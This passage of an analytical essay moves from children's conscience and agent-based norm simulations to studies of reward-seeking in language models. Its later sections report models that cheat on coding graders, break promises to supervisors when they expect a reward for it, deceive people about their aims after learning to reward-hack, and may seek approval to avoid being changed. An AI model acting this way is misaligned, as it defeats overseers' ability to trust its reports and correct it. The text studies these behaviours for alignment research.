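On the ladder of dispositions, these findings most support the step of caring about approval, provided that step includes affection and concern for others' distress. Schmauk's offenders could learn from losing money, so the ability to learn from penalties was not enough to make disapproval effective. Unease and affection also seem to partly substitute for each other. Neither is specific to norms, so children can respond differently to discipline without differing in an inborn norm psychology. But these studies cannot rule out dispositions that all the children shared, such as an expectation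 that rules exist.

### Separating genes from parenting

Most of these studies are observational, so they cannot easily separate the effects of parenting from those of genes. An impulsive father may hit his son and also pass on genes that make the boy impulsive. Children also influence how they are disciplined, since parents will shout more at a boy who ignores quiet requests. In either case, harsh discipline would be correlated with a weak conscience even if it did not cause one.

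Temperament reflects more than genes. Kochanska and Aksan report that measurements of fearfulness at different ages correlate only in the 0.20s to 0.40s, less than measurements of conscience do. A toddler's boldness may partly reflect how her parents have already treated her.

Twin studies suggest that genes matter a great deal. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins at age seven and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous-unemotional children and the rest to genes. But such estimates can include genetic effects that work through parenting, as when children's genes lead them to provoke harsh treatment and the treatment makes them callous.

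Adoption studies remove one of the confounds, because adoptive parents do not pass on their genes to the child. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adoptive families and found that toddlers were more callous-unemotional if their birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour, even though the children had little or no contact with them. This link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave the child a lot of praise and encouragement. Birth mothers also provide the environment before birth, so the link may not be entirely genetic.

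Adoption studies also show that the same parenting can suit one child and not another. *Developmental profiles of child behavior problems from 18 months to 8 years* reports that the benefits of structured parenting varied with genetic risk. The researchers measured structured parenting by how long adoptive mothers spent giving their toddlers instructions during a three-minute clean-up. Leslie Leve and colleagues had found in 2009 that such instructions were associated with fewer behaviour problems in toddlers whose birth parents had more psychological problems, but with more behaviour problems in the other toddlers.

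Comparing identical twins lets researchers study differences in parenting while holding genes constant. In a 2018 study of 227 pairs, Waller and colleagues found that the twin who received harsher and less affectionate treatment tended to be more aggressive and show more callous-unemotional traits. Genetic differences cannot explain this, so experience must have contributed. But one twin may have become more difficult for some other reason, such as an illness or a bad year at school, and the parents may have been reacting to the change.

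## Whether artificial agents keep a norm when sanctions stop

Researchers can copy a trained agent, stop punishing one of the copies, and give both thousands of chances to break the norm. This comes close to rerunning a childhood to find out which experiences mattered, which is impossible with people. Even comparing identical twins is less controlled, because they have different experiences.

### Agents programmed to internalise norms

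Andrighetto and colleagues built their definition of internalisation into an agent called EMIL-I-A. Once the agent recognises that a norm exists, it estimates the chance of punishment from what happens to itself and to others. At first, it violates the norm if that chance is 30% or less.

Meanwhile, the agent keeps track of the norm's salience, which is how important and active the norm seems to be in the group. At each step it adds up evidence from its own behaviour and everyone else's:

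| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent complies | +0.99 |
| The agent violates the norm | −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| Another agent violates the norm and nobody punishes it | −0.66 |
| Another agent punishes a violator without explanation | +0.33 |
| Another agent punishes a violator and adds a message about the norm | +0.99 |
| Another agent reminds others of the norm | +0.99 |

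The agent internalises the norm once the norm's salience has passed a threshold and the agent has weighed the costs and benefits a set number of times, always with the same result. It then complies without calculating, but it keeps updating the salience and goes back to calculating if the salience falls too low. In a later version of the architecture, the agent needed maximum salience and ten identical decisions in a row to internalise a norm. It gave up an internalised norm only when the norm's salience had dropped to zero and a rival norm had overtaken it.

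Andrighetto and colleagues tested the design on groups of 100 agents that met in pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. An agent could give up 1 unit to take 4 from a partner that had refused to cooperate. Ten agents started with the norm of cooperating and reminded the others of it. The rest were a mixture of EMIL-I-A agents and plain reward learners, which had no representation of norms and chose whichever action had earned the most in the past. In one set of simulations, punishment was certain until step 600 and impossible afterwards.

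The reward learners and the agents that weighed only sanctions stopped cooperating once punishment ended. Agents that had internalised the norm kept cooperating, and cooperation lasted longer when there were more of them. With only ten such agents, cooperation was unstable. Groups with more of them also spent less on punishment.

The weights explain why the mix of agents mattered so much. Suppose an internaliser can see 99 other agents after punishment has ended, and nobody sends reminders. If 34 of them defect, they subtract 34 × 0.66 = 22.44 from its evidence for the norm. The other 65 add 65 × 0.33 = 21.45 and its own compliance adds 0.99, so the total added is also 22.44. With one more defector, the norm's salience starts to fall. An internaliser among mostly selfish agents will therefore go back to calculating whether to comply, find that nobody punishes violations and start defecting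 too. The agent could still have internalised the norm if it defects because it thinks the norm has lapsed. But a violation lowers the salience only if nobody punishes it, so these agents still respond to the loss of enforcement, though more slowly than a sanction tracker.

The designers programmed the switch from calculating to complying, so the simulation shows what internalisation could do for a group, but not how feedback might bring it about. EMIL-I-A also acquires something closer to a routine than a goal. It incurs no internal penalty for violating the norm and has stopped considering the alternative, which is how Joshua Epstein described internalisation. The routine stays flexible because the agent monitors the norm's salience. It can therefore detect from others' behaviour that enforcement has ended, which a model-free habitual complier can't do.

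The later version ran in a simulated market where 50 agents could share computer services. One norm required them to share whenever another agent asked, and a competing norm required them to share only if they could offer good quality. As conditions changed, the agents dropped one norm and internalised the other. But in groups where no agent knew either norm at the start, none of them recognised one. When a tenth of the group knew a norm at the start, the others learned it from them. These learners therefore needed other agents who already knew a norm, as well as a built-in mechanism for recognising norms.

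### Taking punishment away from reward learners

The plain reward learners in the prisoner's dilemma failed the removal test, as expected from the worked example at the start. But those learners were very simple. The agents in the berry simulations had much larger networks and had to recognise violators by sight, so they might have learned something more durable.

Köster's team came closest to testing what happens in those simulations when sanctions are removed, by leaving a trained agent alone with a poisonous berry. But learning was switched off, so even an agent that complied out of habit would have avoided the berry forever.

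A proper test would leave learning on. Experimenters could train a population until it reliably avoided pink berries, then copy it into three worlds:

- In one, punishment continues as before.
- In another, violators still change colour and others still fire at them, but a hit no longer costs the target anything.
- In the last, there are no marks and no beam.

Making the punishment beam harmless would remove the penalty while keeping disapproval visible, which is hard to arrange with people. The experimenters would then count how many unpunished violations occurred before the agents stopped following the taboo. They could run the same test on agents with a fixed internal penalty for eating pink berries, as a comparison showing lasting restraint in the same environment.

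Plain learners would probably resume eating pink berries in both worlds without effective punishment, since groups that never had rules did not learn to avoid them. How quickly they relapsed would be more informative. If the taboo collapsed equally fast with and without the harmless beam, disapproval had mattered to the agents only because it took away their points. If the taboo lasted much longer with the beam, they would have learned to mind disapproval itself, at least for a time. Agents with the Classifier Norm Model might even keep punishing violations of a norm they no longer followed, because their design rewards them for enforcing it but not for complying.

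### Changing what a language model expects to be rewarded

Developers train language models first on human text and then on scores that a person or an automated grader gives the models' answers. This second stage makes high-scoring answers more likely. A low score conveys disapproval, so it works as a sanction.

Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's weights after training, so a model that stays honest once the ratings stop may be no different from Köster's agents with learning switched off. But a language model can represent facts about its situation, including what a grader is likely to reward. Researchers can change these beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes.

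Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, so a reward-seeking model is very close to a sanction tracker. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves as its developers want, but for the wrong reason: it considers cheating on a coding task, then does the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

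A reward-seeking model and one that shares its developers' aims will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while the leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how AI models behave, because a model might have imitated any behaviour it read about.

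Højmark and colleagues first tried changing the model's beliefs about one authority at a time, but this gave misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences prevents this inference. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

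They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| How often the model broke its promise | If it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | If it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
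|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues compared odds in their main coding tests because percentages understate differences near 0% and 100%. On this task, the early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task (0.67 against 0.32), and the late version's were about 68 times as high (6.7 against 0.1).

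Højmark and colleagues also looked at coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. Training therefore made it more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

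The late version had received much more feedback than the early one, yet its honesty depended more on what it predicted would be rewarded. This counts against the view that restraint emerges from enough feedback. But the training run was not designed to teach honesty, so it does not show that feedback aimed at honesty would fail.

The experiment also tests resistance to temptation, which is different from a removal test. The copy that broke its promise 87% of the time had learned that the grader would reward finishing the task, and even an agent that has internalised a norm will violate it for a large enough gain. Researchers could add a third copy that learns that no grader checks whether it keeps its promises. If that copy broke them as rarely as the one that expected a reward for honesty, its honesty would not depend on the reward. If it broke them far more often, it would be acting much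 like a sanction tracker.

The trend may not hold for all models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce it, but reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce reward-seeking.

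Højmark and colleagues describe two motives for seeking a grader's approval, which their method can't tell apart. A model might want approval for its own sake, which would put it on the second step of the ladder of dispositions. Or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Models with either motive could behave alike while a grader is present, but only a model with the second would have a settled aim to pursue once nobody was grading it.

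### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training selects for behaviour that earns reward, and other traits can spread along with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it reads:

change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

In training, reward corresponds to fitness. The covariance between a trait and reward is positive if answers that show the trait tend to get more reward than answers that don't. In a small artificial example, the reward depended only on how good an action was, but a separate trait was more common among good actions. The trait spread even though the reward did not depend on it, much as altruistic norms hitchhike on useful ones in Gintis's model. When the trait was more common among bad actions, it declined.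 If no action showed the trait at the start, training could not increase it, so this kind of feedback needs an existing tendency to reinforce.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

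A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either by using a trick that works only in one environment or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. At first, it is 1,000 times as likely to use the trick. Training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each time a strategy succeeds in a round, its weight is multiplied by 1.01.

| Number of environments | Growth of each local trick | Growth of the general strategy | Result in each environment |
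|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ | The trick stays 1,000 times as likely |
| 2 | 1.01⁵⁰⁰ | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ | The trick is about 7 times as likely |
| 10 | 1.01¹⁰⁰ | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ | The general strategy is about 8 times as likely |

Both strategies earn the same amount in every round. The general one becomes dominant because every environment reinforces it, while each trick is reinforced only in its own share of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a different toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if the model is initially very unlikely to do it.

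Another advantage of reward-seeking is its simplicity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model that aims directly at reward doesn't need to reason further about why reward would serve some other goal.

Reward-seeking works in almost every training environment, but doing what the user wants and being honest also work in most of them, provided the graders reward these behaviours. Varied training should therefore favour all three strategies. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders make mistakes, because a model that aims at the score will exploit a mistake that an honest model would ignore. So which strategy spreads should depend on how common each is at the start and how accurate the graders are.

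OpenAI has reported some evidence that good traits can spread in this way. In June 2026, it described on its alignment blog how it used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to target beneficial traits. Models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when people or programs tried to undermine them. One would expect this kind of transfer if the models had internalised the traits, but a reward-seeking model that treated the new situations as further tests could show it too.

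Reward-seeking is also difficult to train away. Developers usually correct a model by penalising bad behaviour, but a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the penalties will not behave badly during training. If it does misbehave, the penalty may teach it only what this grader dislikes in this setting. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Grusec and Goodnow describe a similar problem in children who learn what annoys a parent without accepting the reason.

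### What a model learns from being rewarded for cheating

A model's understanding of a rewarded act can also affect what it learns from the reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks because the graders missed the cheating and rewarded it. The models then also started to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming tests, for example by deceiving people about their aims or cooperating with malicious users.

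The researchers then repeated the training with slightly different instructions, which presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated in nearly every case, but their misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The acts and the rewards were much the same, so the difference must have come from how the instructions changed the meaning of the acts.

A plausible explanation is that human text associates cheating with other kinds of dishonesty. Rewarding a model for something forbidden makes it more like a character who does forbidden things, whereas rewarding it for something permitted teaches it only a technique. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the instructions change the model's answer to the question "What kind of person am I?" The mild threats in Lepper's experiment may have made children more honest in a similar way.

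This effect depends on what the model already knows. An agent in the berry world has no concept of cheating, so no choice of wording could change what it learned from a reward. Language models have acquired an understanding of norms from people before they receive the feedback, so it can strengthen or weaken a whole group of related habits at once.

Højmark and colleagues caution that changing the instructions is only a partial remedy and can still lead to undesirable behaviour. They also found that cheating and reward-seeking are linked. An open model's behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 86 for a version trained to cheat.

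### Proposed signs of internalisation

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, applies Parsons's sociology to large societies of AI agents that meet on the internet. Without assuming that agents have human emotions, Ruan argues that an agent's training and later interactions with others could give it dispositions that function like Parsons's need-dispositions. These dispositions would have to influence the agent's behaviour, persist across contexts, and be visible to researchers who examine its internal workings.

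Ruan proposes three tests, but a sanction tracker could pass each of them:

| Proposed sign of internalisation | How a sanction tracker could show it |
|---|---|
| The agent resists pressure to break the norms it has learned | It expects a penalty for giving in |
| It behaves consistently in situations unlike those in its training | It expects similar grading everywhere |
| It responds differently to appeals to a norm than to arbitrary pressure | Appeals to a norm are better predictors of sanctions |

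The last sign is especially weak, because distinguishing a legitimate demand from an arbitrary one requires only normative competence. Ruan cites evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where replies that enforced a norm drew a distinctive response. In a sample of 5,712, the difference was far too large to be due to chance, but the correlation was only about 0.09, so whether a reply enforced a norm accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how agents responded. Ruan accepts that the effect is small and calls it proto-social.

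The standard for rejecting the claim is also lenient, because Ruan would give it up only if agents uniformly failed all three tests. If they did, Ruan says, societies of agents would have to rely on outside sanctions and on holding the agents' owners responsible. The institutions Ruan recommends would stay the same, but they would enforce compliance instead of monitoring what agents had internalised.

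The same paper also makes a more useful prediction. An agent that has adopted its owner's values should resist pressure to break them even when the owner is absent, whereas one that merely complies should quickly revert. This removal test would expose a sanction tracker that believed it was unobserved, but it would not detect an agent that keeps the norm only out of habit, particularly if the model has stopped learning.

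*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes training models in an invented worldview called Simulation Theology and lists five signs that they have internalised it. The most important sign for distinguishing internalisation from sanction tracking is that deception and harmful acts should be equally rare whether or not anything suggests that someone is watching. This should also hold in unfamiliar situations that don't mention the worldview. But a model that always suspects it is being graded would pass this test even if it behaved well only to avoid sanctions.

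Another of the five signs is that the model's behaviour should change when researchers strengthen or weaken its belief in the worldview. This would show that the belief affects what the model does, which talk about the worldview would not show. But if a model believes it will be punished for doing harm, its behaviour will also vary with the strength of that belief. The change is evidence of internalisation only if the belief is about what is right rather than what will happen to the model.

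The framework also uses evidence from inside the network, with the caveat that even a model with all five signs might be faking in a way the methods fail to detect. Ruan hopes that researchers will one day identify an agent's motives by examining its internal workings, but acknowledges that current methods fall well short.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers weakened the influence of this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The same intervention could test whether a norm depends on expected sanctions. If a model keeps its promises only because it expects a grader to approve, weakening its representation of the grader should make it break more of them. A model that had internalised honesty should still keep them, but so should one that kept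 them out of habit.
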